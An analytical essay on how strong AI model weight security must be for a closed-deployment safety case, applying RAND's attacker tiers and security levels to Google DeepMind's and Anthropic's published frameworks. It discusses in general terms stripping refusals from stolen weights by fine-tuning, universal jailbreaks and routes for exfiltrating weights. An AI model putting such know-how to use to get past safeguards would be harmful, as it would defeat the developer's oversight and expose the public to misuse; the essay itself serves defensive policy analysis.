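# How strong weight security must be for a closed-deployment AI safety argument: matching security levels to attackers

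## Why a closed deployment depends on weight security, and how attackers and defences are ranked

Weight security is the part of computer security that aims to prevent unauthorised people from copying a trained AI model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes each weight as the strength of a connection between nodes in a neural network, and training as the repeated adjustment of those strengths. The largest models' weights fill terabytes of storage. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but its weights are files that can be copied cheaply, and a copy runs as well as the original.

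Meta and DeepSeek have published model weights that anyone can download and run. Other developers use a closed deployment, in which they keep the weights on their own servers and customers reach the model through a chat application or a programming interface. Some also let customers adapt the model through that interface without giving them the weights. Every request and answer passes through systems the developer controls, so the developer can refuse requests, filter and record traffic, and cut off users.

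Developers rely on that control when they argue that a capable model is safe to offer. The formal version of such an argument is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "acceptably safe in a given operational context", in the words of Bengio and colleagues. In a closed-deployment safety case, the developer grants that the model could help someone do serious harm. It claims, however, that everyone who uses the model does so through the service, that the service's safeguards stop or catch those who would use it for that harm, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. The first of these claims holds only if no one steals the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

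Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains this kind of reasoning. Google sets thresholds, called critical capability levels, at which a model without protective measures may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. When a model reaches a misuse threshold, Google will accept the risk of releasing it on two conditions. First, the deployment safeguards must have reduced the risk far enough. Second, the weights must have the security level Google recommends for that threshold, unless Google judges the protection adequate on other grounds, for example because similar models elsewhere are protected to the same level. Google's definition of misuse covers harm done with stolen models as well as harm done through the service. However, Google uses the safety case to assess the deployment safeguards and checks security separately, with penetration tests and other assessments, so the safety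 case alone may give only half of the argument.

### What happens to the safeguards when the weights leave

Most safeguards on a closed service are refusals, classifiers, monitoring or account bans. Only the refusals remain if someone steals the weights, because the developer trains the model itself to decline dangerous requests. But anyone who has the weights can train the model further, and according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, relatively few training examples are enough to remove such safeguards while the model keeps its full capabilities.

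Classifiers are separate programs that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They run beside the model on the developer's servers, and a thief who loads the weights on other machines has no reason to run them. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy because none of its traffic reaches them, and banning accounts doesn't stop the thief, who can use the copy without one.

A developer can fix a flaw in a closed service for every user at once, but cannot fix copies held elsewhere, which is why Bengio and colleagues call the release of weights irreversible. They add that thieves would face none of the legal, commercial and reputational pressure that gives companies a reason to deploy carefully. Theft may also make the original service easier to attack. People can use openly available weights to look for weaknesses in similar closed models, without the monitoring that makes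 such work hard from outside. A stolen copy should be at least as useful for this, since it is the same model.

When Google DeepMind (2025) began recommending security levels for its thresholds, it wrote that access to weights "allows removal of most safeguards". One possible exception is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering resisted later harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added after training, though it may also reduce useful abilities. But this kind of safeguard works by making the model less able. To the extent that it succeeds, the model is less dangerous whoever holds it, and the developer has less need to keep it secret. A developer who relies on a closed deployment is usually conceding that the model still has the dangerous ability.

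Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, says a thief would need computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, the fixed structure into which the weights fit. The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The report estimates the cost of computing at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, five dollars buys roughly 750,000 words of output. For comparison, the report cites a reported $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

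It is less clear whether anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024, says that a model near the frontier at the time has leaked irreversibly at least once and perhaps twice. Both statements can be true if a leak does not count as a theft. The distinction matters little for a closed-deployment argument, because in either case people outside the service can run the model.

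### Five tiers of attacker

No developer can protect weights against everyone at an acceptable price, so anyone who claims that weights are secure has to specify which attackers they are secure against. RAND developed terms for this in an interim report in 2023 and a full report in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, security staff at AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They sorted attacks into five tiers of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions unchanged, and the table below condenses them.

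| Tier | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; skilled hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
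| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access (insiders: few resources, real access) | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on, one year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
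| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the most capable states rank highest |

The figures are rough upper limits. An OC4 operation, for example, is at most about as capable as a hundred people working for a year. The short titles are meant to help intuition, and the definition applies where the two disagree.

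The tiers rank operations rather than organisations. According to the definitions, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations that such a state cares about most. The same intelligence service can therefore be an OC4 attacker to one company and an OC5 attacker to another, so whether a state could steal a model depends on how badly it wants that model.

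The budget column can also mislead, because it covers only spending on the one operation and leaves out infrastructure the attacker already owns. A newcomer therefore doesn't become an OC4 attacker just by spending $10 million. RAND points out that a state that has already developed its tools can attack one more target for much less than the full cost of developing them.

RAND deliberately simplified by ranking all attackers on a single scale. Attackers vary in money, skill, numbers, infrastructure and prior access, but RAND gives each tier every capacity of the tiers below it. It describes the tiers as thresholds along a continuum. The scale fits outside hackers fairly well, but it fits insiders, whom RAND places in OC3, less well.

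The 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applies the same tiers to the techniques and know-how for building models, rather than to weights. A thief who takes those still needs computing power, data and engineers to train a model. Stolen weights can be used more or less as they are, so the closed-deployment argument depends first on weight security.

### How the researchers rated the routes to the weights

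To work out what each tier could do, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct routes by which someone could get closer to a copy of the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. Unauthorised physical access has seven routes. Human intelligence (recruiting or manipulating people) and attacks specific to AI systems have five each. Running unauthorised code, compromising credentials and undermining the access-control system have four each. Bypassing the main security system entirely, unusual forms of access to data or networks, and the supply chain have three each. RAND included a route if its researchers found evidence of real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that are not public.

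The researchers then scored each route from 1 to 5 for each tier. The score is an estimate of how likely a single operation of that tier is to succeed by that route against an average technology company with only basic protection. Success means getting meaningfully closer to the weights, since real attacks usually combine several routes. Where a tier contains very different actors, the score reflects the actor that would be best at that attack. The researchers describe the scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than strict averages, and they overrode experts who called something infeasible when documented cases showed otherwise.

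A protection against a given route is first included at the lowest security level whose matching attacker tier scores above 1 on that route. Eight of the 38 routes scored 1 for every tier up to OC3 and higher than 1 for OC4 or OC5. A company could therefore be well defended against criminals without having done anything about those eight routes.

The scores are more reliable for OC1 to OC3, where the experts largely agreed, than for OC4 and OC5, where they diverged. The experts also agreed about ordinary digital attacks but gave very varied answers about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The upper scores may be too low. Many of the national security experts told the researchers that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, and a list built from known cases will miss attacks that only states can carry out. The scores also describe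 feasibility in 2024 and mostly assume a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers at home.

### Five levels of protection

Each attacker tier has a security level with the same number, from SL1 to SL5. The levels are cumulative, so an organisation at SL4 also has everything in SL1 to SL3. The table pairs each goal with a few of the protections RAND associates with it.

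| Level | What it should thwart | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login; a log of who has accessed the weights; prompt software updates |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic professional efforts (OC2) | Weights kept on servers and never on laptops; hardware security keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; several people must authorise sensitive access; an insider-threat programme |
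| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields the weights while a processor is using them; hardware checked down to its source code |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights not in production use; supervised access for everyone; protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

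The definitions make weaker claims at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. The word "most" first appears at SL2, and an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by the best-resourced states, so even a developer that had fully reached SL5 could not say that those states are unable to steal its model.

Much of the difference between security levels is redundancy. The benchmark calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, assuming that a better attacker will already have found a way through some of them. Another measure is a physical cap on outgoing data, which hinders theft more than ordinary use because a frontier model's weights are very large and its answers are small. At one megabyte per second, one terabyte takes about eleven and a half days to transfer, which gives a security team that long to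 notice. The experts argued heatedly over this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and ruinous to legitimate use.

SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of good practice that any careful technology company would recognise. From SL4 upwards, the measures considerably reduce productivity and convenience, and some require changes to data centre setup. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable attackers, and that the missing protections might take about five years to develop. A developer would probably also need help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 paper, is a first attempt to turn the SL5 goal into written requirements for AI data centres.

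### A level's goal and its benchmark

"SL3" can mean either a goal or a benchmark. The goal is a system that can probably keep out criminal syndicates and insiders. The benchmark is a list of measures that the researchers, after several rounds of consultation, estimated to be the minimum needed to meet that goal. RAND says the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them.

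A company might reach the goal with a somewhat different set of measures from those listed, and the researchers allow for that. It might also implement every listed measure and still fail, because the routes to the weights are largely independent and strength on one does not make up for a gap on another. One forgotten copy on a less protected machine is enough for a thief to get the weights. The researchers looked at five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. A thief will target whichever is weakest, so a developer that secures its public service to SL3 but its research machines only to SL2 has SL2 security for a closed-deployment argument.

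At higher security levels, it is less clear how well the benchmark tracks the goal. The interviewed experts agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2, but disagreed about details at SL3 and about fundamentals at SL4 and SL5. Their views ranged from the claim that the SL3 list would suffice against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Given this disagreement, a developer's statement that it has implemented the SL4 list is fairly weak evidence that an OC4 attacker would fail. The safety argument depends on meeting the goal, and a completed checklist is one piece of evidence for that, alongside realistic attack exercises by outsiders and whatever is known about past breaches.

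RAND also does not say which model needs which security level. It names some of the considerations, including what the model can do, whether those abilities threaten national security, and whether comparable abilities are available by other means, but leaves the decision to others. Similarly, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say their extension of the framework describes what it would probably take to protect an asset if an organisation wants to defend it against an attacker of a given strength. The choice of attacker therefore has to come from outside the framework, and for a closed deployment it can come from the safety argument itself.

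### The condition a closed-deployment argument has to meet

Take some particular harm that the developer's argument rules out. Let U be the set of actors who could use the stolen model to cause that harm. Let T(N) be the set of actors able to steal the weights when the developer holds security level N. Thieves do not always keep what they steal, so let T*(N) be T(N) together with everyone who ends up with the weights because a member of T(N) sold, gave, leaked or in turn lost them. The closed-deployment argument holds only if

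T*(N) ∩ U = ∅

that is, only if nobody who can steal the weights, and nobody to whom the weights then pass, is able to do the harm. The required security level is the lowest N for which this is true.

Weight security is necessary for the safety argument but not sufficient. It addresses only people who might obtain the weights, so the service's safeguards must still work against people who misuse the model through the service. RAND's security levels do not help with that, because misuse through the legitimate interface was outside the study's scope.

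Because the levels are cumulative, T(N) never grows as N rises. If the condition holds at SL3, it also holds at SL4, as long as the extra security does not change who passes weights to whom. The developer can therefore look for the lowest sufficient level, though there may not be one. If U contains a state that would pay for an OC5 operation, and SL5 only plausibly stops most such operations, the developer cannot make the argument for that harm at any level on the scale.

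Both U and the required security level depend on the harm. One model can need SL2 for one claim and SL4 for another, and a developer that wants to make both claims has to meet SL4. Who belongs in U is often a matter of judgement. The wording of the claim also matters, because claiming that the model will not be involved in any attack of some kind rules out more than claiming that it will not enable attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

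Counting every actor as either inside or outside T(N) is a simplification. Security that will "likely thwart" an operation still leaves some chance of success, and that chance grows with repeated attempts. Suppose each operation has an independent 5 per cent chance of getting the weights (an illustrative number, since RAND gives no such figure). Ten operations would then have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success. A developer therefore has to decide how small the chance of theft must be before it treats an actor as outside T(N), and that depends on how bad the harm would be.

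Suppose a developer claims that its model will not enable anyone to cause a week-long blackout of a regional power grid who could not already cause one. Three actors want the weights. A hobbyist can mount OC1 attacks, but could not cause the blackout even with the model's help. A criminal syndicate can mount OC3 attacks, and could cause the blackout only with the model. A state intelligence service is willing to mount an OC4 operation to steal the weights, but can already cause the blackout with its own people. Under the developer's wording of the claim, only the syndicate is in U.

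| Level held | Who can steal the weights | Does the argument survive if thieves keep the weights? | Does it survive if the state service lets the syndicate have them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Syndicate, state service | No | No |
| SL2 | Syndicate, state service | No | No |
| SL3 | State service | Yes | No |
| SL4 | Nobody | Yes | Yes |

If thieves keep the weights to themselves, the developer needs SL3. The state service can still steal the model at that level, but its theft does not make the developer's claim false. If the service might sell the weights to the syndicate, or store them so carelessly that the syndicate can steal them, the developer needs SL4, even though the list of dangerous actors has not changed. Moving from SL1 to SL2 does not help the developer in either case, because neither level stops the syndicate.

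If a later model also enables the hobbyist to cause the blackout, U grows but both answers stay the same. SL1 already keeps the hobbyist from stealing the weights, and the developer already needs SL3 because of the syndicate. The hobbyist becomes a problem only if someone who can get past SL3 puts a copy of the weights where hobbyists can find it.

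## The view that security need only stop the people the model would make dangerous

In the blackout example, the state service could steal weights protected at SL3 without falsifying the developer's claim, because it could already cause a blackout unaided. Some developers apply this reasoning generally when choosing a security level. They ask who gains uplift from the model, meaning extra ability to cause the harm, and choose security that keeps those people away from the weights.

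The rule allows low security only if the people who would gain most from the model are also bad at stealing it, and there is some reason to expect that. A model that can guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure helps the beginner a great deal, but it helps a state weapons laboratory very little because the laboratory already employs people who know the procedure. Stealing weights from a competent company takes money, skilled staff and patience, which the state has and the beginner lacks.

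If abilities line up in this way, then at some security level well below SL5, everyone who could still steal the model has little use for it. The developer can stop at that level even if the harm in question is very grave. The severity of the harm affects how confident the developer must be that a thief will fail, but not which attackers the security must stop.

Stopping there also saves money and time. RAND expects the measures at SL4 and above to reduce productivity considerably, and researchers who need a colleague's approval before touching the weights will probably run fewer experiments. If a developer spends heavily to keep out a foreign intelligence service that can already cause the harm in question, the spending doesn't reduce the risk of that harm, and it takes up engineers' time that could have gone into improving the classifiers that beginners encounter.

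### Google DeepMind's three misuse thresholds

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) has a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, one for cyberattacks and one for manipulation. It recommends security level SL2+ for all three, but the stated reasons differ.

| Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do | Reason for recommending no more than SL2+ |
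|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift level 1 | Give actors with low to medium resources uplift in "reference scenarios", adding to expected harm on a severe scale | The actors likely to gain most are unlikely to be able to steal weights as well as OC3 groups can |
| Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to add to expected harm on a severe scale | Automated cyber-defence and social adaptation could limit the damage, so the cost of more security to innovation is probably not justified |
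| Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory) | Systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in certain high-stakes settings, adding to expected harm on a severe scale | The harm arrives more slowly, and social defences against large-scale misuse are viable |

For all three, the added harm is relative to a world without generative AI.

Only the CBRN reason is based on who would gain uplift. Google DeepMind first concedes that defences against some of these weapons are hard to build and that a leak "could be highly damaging". Since society cannot be relied on to limit the harm from a theft, the case for moderate security depends entirely on the likely users having little ability to steal the weights.

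On cyber, Google DeepMind's reasoning is the opposite. It accepts that a model this useful for attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", who are strong thieves, and relies on defenders to limit the consequences. In its reasoning on manipulation, it does not mention thieves. It calls that threshold exploratory and research on the subject nascent, so the threshold is probably the least settled of the three.

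The thresholds have changed more than the reasons. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (February 2025) recommended plain SL2 for CBRN and cyber misuse and had no manipulation threshold. Its CBRN threshold covered models that gave a "low-resourced actor" significant help with scientific protocols, substantially increasing that actor's ability to cause a mass-casualty event. One cyber threshold covered models that drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations. The other covered models that cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks at least tenfold compared with using 2024 AI tools.

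In September 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) replaced the two cyber thresholds with one, added manipulation and kept SL2 throughout. Announcing it in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote that the company had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest treatment. The CBRN threshold now covered actors with "low to medium" resources.

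That change affects the argument from uplift because it enlarges U, the set of people who must not get the weights. A group of four with $100,000 is plausibly medium-resourced, and it exceeds OC2 (one person with at most $10,000) but falls short of an OC3 syndicate. SL2 aims only to stop most OC2 attacks, so its definition gives no assurance against such a group. Google DeepMind said that these actors fall short of OC3, but that is not enough to justify SL2.

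### What SL2+ adds to SL2

Version 3.1 raised the recommendation to SL2+ in April 2026, which partly closes that gap. SL2+ is Google DeepMind's own level and does not appear on RAND's scale. It adds to SL2 measures against insiders and against well-resourced outside attackers who do not work for a state.

Google DeepMind's examples of added measures include a dedicated insider-risk team, background and identity checks on staff with sensitive access, and inspection of training data for signs of tampering. The company also lists isolated environments for processing untrusted inputs, exercises that simulate attacks by well-resourced adversaries, and a team that hunts for intruders and can respond at any hour. By contrast, the examples for plain SL2 in version 3.0 were mostly ordinary controls such as authentication, secure storage of the model and physical security.

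SL2+ is weaker than SL3 in the same framework. Google DeepMind's listed measures for SL3 include stopping any single person from reaching the weights alone and preventing data from leaving. A developer at SL2+ would therefore vet its staff and look for intruders, but might not require a second person to approve access to the weights. All these lists are illustrative, and Google DeepMind says it follows the goals of RAND's levels, not the benchmarks. It also describes its recommendations as minimums that its actual security may often exceed.

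It is unclear which attackers SL2+ would keep out. Google DeepMind says only that the extra measures in SL2+ are "designed to address risks" from well-resourced non-state groups. Such a group is roughly an OC3 outsider, the kind of attacker SL3 is meant to stop. SL2+ presumably stops more attackers than SL2, but a developer cannot infer from the label that it stops criminal syndicates.

The reasons for the three recommendations barely changed when the level rose. The same sentences supported SL2 for cyber misuse in September 2025 and SL2+ in April 2026. The CBRN reason is also nearly identical, but it fits the new level less well. If the people who gain most cannot mount OC3 operations, it is unclear why a developer should add measures against OC3-like groups. The added protection may well be sensible, but the published reasoning does not explain why the level should be SL2+ rather than the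 one above or below it.

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a staff member of the AI policy research group GovAI, welcomes the higher standard but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a particular problem for an argument from uplift, because outsiders cannot easily check who would gain from a model when the framework does not describe the reference scenarios.

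Version 3.1 added a lower CBRN threshold for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind recommends no security level for this threshold. The commentary also notes that Google DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Whether a model needs SL2+ at all can depend on that distinction.

### Anthropic's first weapons threshold

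Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses the same kind of reasoning for chemical and biological weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A model reaches the policy's first threshold for these weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known types of them and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

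At that point, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue convincingly that neither the product nor a stolen copy of the weights would much raise the chance of "individual users and relatively small teams" causing a catastrophe. A closed-deployment argument has to meet nearly the same condition, with individuals and small teams as U. Anthropic expects the argument to require precautions against opportunistic theft of the weights, such as central control over third-party applications and software updates.

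The word "opportunistic" sets a low bar for a weapons threshold. RAND uses it for OC2, and Anthropic's older and weaker security standard, ASL-2, aimed to thwart "most opportunistic attackers". Read literally, the industry recommendation amounts to roughly SL2. Anthropic plans stronger security for its own models by maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections.

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is a set of safeguards for both the service and the weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied them in May 2025 to its model Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The security half requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

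Among outside attackers, the standard covers politically motivated hackers, criminal hacker groups, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, and state-sponsored programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance by devising a new chain of attacks. It also excludes roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks on zero-day flaws, which are weaknesses the software's maker does not yet know about. The standard covers only some insiders.

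In RAND's terms, this requires security against outsiders up to OC3 but not OC4. Anthropic introduced more than 100 new controls to meet that requirement. An employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation, and the access then expires automatically. Company machines run only approved software. Anthropic also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. About 5 per cent of its employees worked on security or closely related tasks. Google DeepMind lists measures like second-person authorisation and limits on outgoing data under SL3, not SL2+.

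Two developers who reason from uplift about similar weapons reach different answers. Google DeepMind thinks the likely users could not mount OC3 attacks, and it recommends security somewhat above SL2. Anthropic says its own security must resist organised crime and terrorist groups.

Anthropic excludes the strongest attackers purely on the argument from uplift, saying that further testing "should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm". The exclusion would fail if tests showed the model helping trained specialists as well as beginners, because a state programme could then gain from stealing it. By the same logic, Anthropic's policy asks for much stronger security once a model could stand in for the world's scarce weapons experts, since well-funded teams would then gain too. The level of security this view recommends can therefore rise above moderate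 as stronger actors begin to benefit.

Testing can show what information a model can provide and how well people can learn from it, but not whether one of those ten non-state groups employs a microbiologist. To find that out, Anthropic needs information about the groups themselves.

### One thief or many users

When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, it gave another reason for not extending ASL-3 to every possible thief. Its threat models for CBRN weapons involved large numbers of people having access to an unguarded model, and it considered a universal jailbreak (a way of writing prompts that reliably defeats a service's safeguards) more likely than a theft to give them that access. Anthropic used this argument to justify leaving certain insiders out of scope, but it applies equally to outside thieves.

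Suppose, for illustration, that each malicious person with an unguarded model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A jailbreak that reaches 1,000 such people creates a risk of nearly 10 per cent. A stolen copy shared among five such people creates a risk of about 0.05 per cent. On these numbers, the developer should put most of its effort into preventing jailbreaks, unless the thief publishes the weights.

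However, a person who steals the weights gets more than a person who uses a jailbreak. Anthropic found that some jailbreaks make the model significantly less capable, and it aims to reinforce its classifiers against a newly discovered jailbreak within days or weeks. A stolen copy keeps its full abilities, and Anthropic cannot patch it. Anthropic also expects most of the danger to come from long processes that require repeated interactions with the model, and it acknowledges that stolen weights would allow such "persistent and unfettered access". Each determined thief could therefore be far more dangerous than the average person who copies a jailbreak from a forum, so counting users alone understates the harm from theft.

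### Whether weak weapon-makers are weak thieves

The CBRN version of the view depends on a correlation between the ability to make weapons and the ability to steal weights. Some correlation is likely because money helps with both, but the skills have little in common. A ransomware gang of ten experienced hackers can mount an OC3 operation even if none of them has ever worked in a laboratory. The model would help them make weapons as much as it would help any other beginner. At SL2, they could steal the weights, and the model would make them dangerous.

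One answer is that such gangs want money, and a biological attack would not earn them any. That is reasonable for most criminals but not for terrorist organisations, and RAND lists well-resourced ones among its OC3 examples. Such a group might also hire hackers if it lacks the skill itself.

Google DeepMind's wording also leaves a gap, because it refers to the actors "likely to experience the most CBRN uplift", while a closed-deployment argument has to account for everyone who gains enough to matter. To take invented figures, suppose a model raises a lone beginner's chance of carrying out an attack from 0.01 per cent to 1 per cent, and that of an organised group with some scientific staff from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. The beginner's chance grows a hundredfold while the group's only doubles, but the group gains ten percentage points to the beginner's roughly one, and it is far more likely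 to be able to steal the model. The people with the largest relative uplift therefore need not be the ones who determine the required level of security.

Neither company has published evidence about how closely the two abilities go together. Anthropic understandably withholds details of its threat models to avoid encouraging attempts. Without such evidence, if a model helps beginners make weapons, the argument from uplift supports security against OC3 outsiders better than it supports SL2. Anthropic's ASL-3 aims for security against those outsiders, and SL2+ moves towards it.

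### Tolerating a theft

The cyber threshold needs a different defence because the uplift argument there supports more security. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that a model at its upper cyber threshold could help "fairly well-resourced threat actors" attack critical infrastructure and government bodies more cheaply, and so perhaps much more often. Such actors gain from the model, and some can get past SL2+. A state that could already carry out ten such attacks a year gains uplift if the model lets it carry out fifty, even if it learns to do nothing new. A developer at SL2+ therefore cannot claim that anyone able to steal the weights would have no use for them.

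What the developer can say instead is that a safety argument has to limit total harm, and that preventing theft is only a means to that end. Let p(a, N) be the chance that actor a obtains the weights when the developer holds security level N. Let h(a) be the extra harm that the actor would then cause, after defenders have responded. The argument holds if

Σ p(a, N) × h(a) ≤ B

where the sum runs over all actors and B is the most extra harm the developer is prepared to accept. Keeping every dangerous actor out is one way to satisfy this. Another is for h(a) to be small for the actors who get in. If a state has a 50 per cent chance of stealing the model and would cause 1 unit of extra harm with it, the state adds 0.5 to the sum. A syndicate with a 2 per cent chance that would cause 100 units adds 2. The developer should then worry more about the syndicate, although the state is much more likely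 to succeed.

This is a legitimate safety argument, since a developer making a safety case claims that a system is acceptably safe, not that it is free of risk. It also fits Google DeepMind's stated method of treating proportionality as central and weighing safety against innovation. But the developer can no longer claim that everyone who uses the model does so through the service, and must instead claim that some states may run it without safeguards and that the result would be tolerable. That requires estimates of how likely theft is, how much damage would follow and how much is acceptable. Google DeepMind publishes none of these for its cyber threshold and says its risk assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

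The estimate of h(a) depends heavily on adaptation, and the framework refers specifically to adaptation "as a response to exfiltration". Defenders can respond to a theft only if they know about it, and RAND's experts thought that the best state attacks are rarely discovered. Defenders would more plausibly adapt to the general spread of such models, whether or not anyone detects a particular theft. This could reduce the damage, but hospitals and power companies with old equipment would probably be slow to benefit.

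In version 2.0, Google DeepMind went further and called the net harm of exfiltration "relatively ambiguous", because cyber-defence may improve as models do. This seems to confuse the effect of better models with the effect of theft, since defenders can use the model through the closed service whether or not anyone steals it. Theft gives attackers an unguarded copy when they would otherwise have only the guarded version. That makes the situation worse, though good defences may limit the difference to a small one.

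If moderate security is acceptable because society will adapt, the weights need the most protection in the months before it has adapted. A limited release can give defenders time to prepare, but a theft during that period would cut that time short. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being. The decision is only indirect evidence about the cyber threshold, but it gives some reason to doubt that society could cope with a stolen copy, which would have fewer safeguards than the version Google held back.

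If a stolen model at the manipulation threshold shifts opinions over months, researchers and platforms have a chance to notice the campaign and counter it. Defenders may have less time at the cyber threshold. But they still cannot withdraw the model, so they have to keep countering its effects for as long as the thief uses it. States that already run influence campaigns would have an obvious use for such a model, and SL2+ does not aim to stop them from stealing it. The case for SL2+ at this threshold therefore also depends on accepting some thefts by capable attackers.

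## The view that security must stop the most capable state attackers

A developer can tolerate a state stealing its model only if the state would do limited extra harm with it. Some abilities could make that harm very large, and states would be among those who gain most from them. For example, a model that could replace a leading AI laboratory's researchers would be very useful to a government with a data centre that can run thousands of copies, but of little use to a lone hobbyist without one.

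For abilities like this, the actors who could use the stolen model are largely the same ones who could steal it. U, the set of actors who must not get the weights, then includes states that can mount OC4 operations, so the closed-deployment argument fails at any level below SL4. If one of those states would mount an OC5 operation, the argument fails at SL4 too. Anyone who accepts moderate security for a model that only helps beginners, because beginners are bad at stealing weights, must by the same reasoning accept that this model needs very strong security.

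Anthropic and Google both recommend strong security for such models. Their recommendations are for the whole industry.

| Developer | Threshold | What a model at the threshold can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automated research and development | Replace the company's research staff at competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress | Roughly SL4 |
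| Google | AI research acceleration | Has already made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | SL3 |
| Google | AI research automation | Do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | SL4 |

### Weapons that still need a world-leading specialist

Anthropic's first weapons threshold concerns known weapons and people with basic training. The second, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), concerns new weapons that could cause an event at least as bad as COVID-19. A model reaches the second threshold if a well-resourced team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhD graduates from top programmes.

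A private team like that has more money than the $1 million limit for an OC3 operation but lacks the state resources of an OC4 attacker, so SL3 would probably keep it out. The case for SL4 comes from governments that have a competent intelligence service and capable biologists but lack the one specialist who could make a new weapon work. The model would take that specialist's place, so these governments belong in U.

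SL4 is a reasonable match for the attackers who would gain most from stealing the weights. The few states able to mount OC5 operations would gain less, because they are probably also best able to recruit world-leading specialists. This is a guess, since the expertise needed for such operations is quite different from the specialists' expertise, and it may be wrong for a particular state.

Anthropic's plan for its own models is weaker than its recommendation to the industry. At this threshold, Anthropic will apply protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses, but ASL-3 does not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company.

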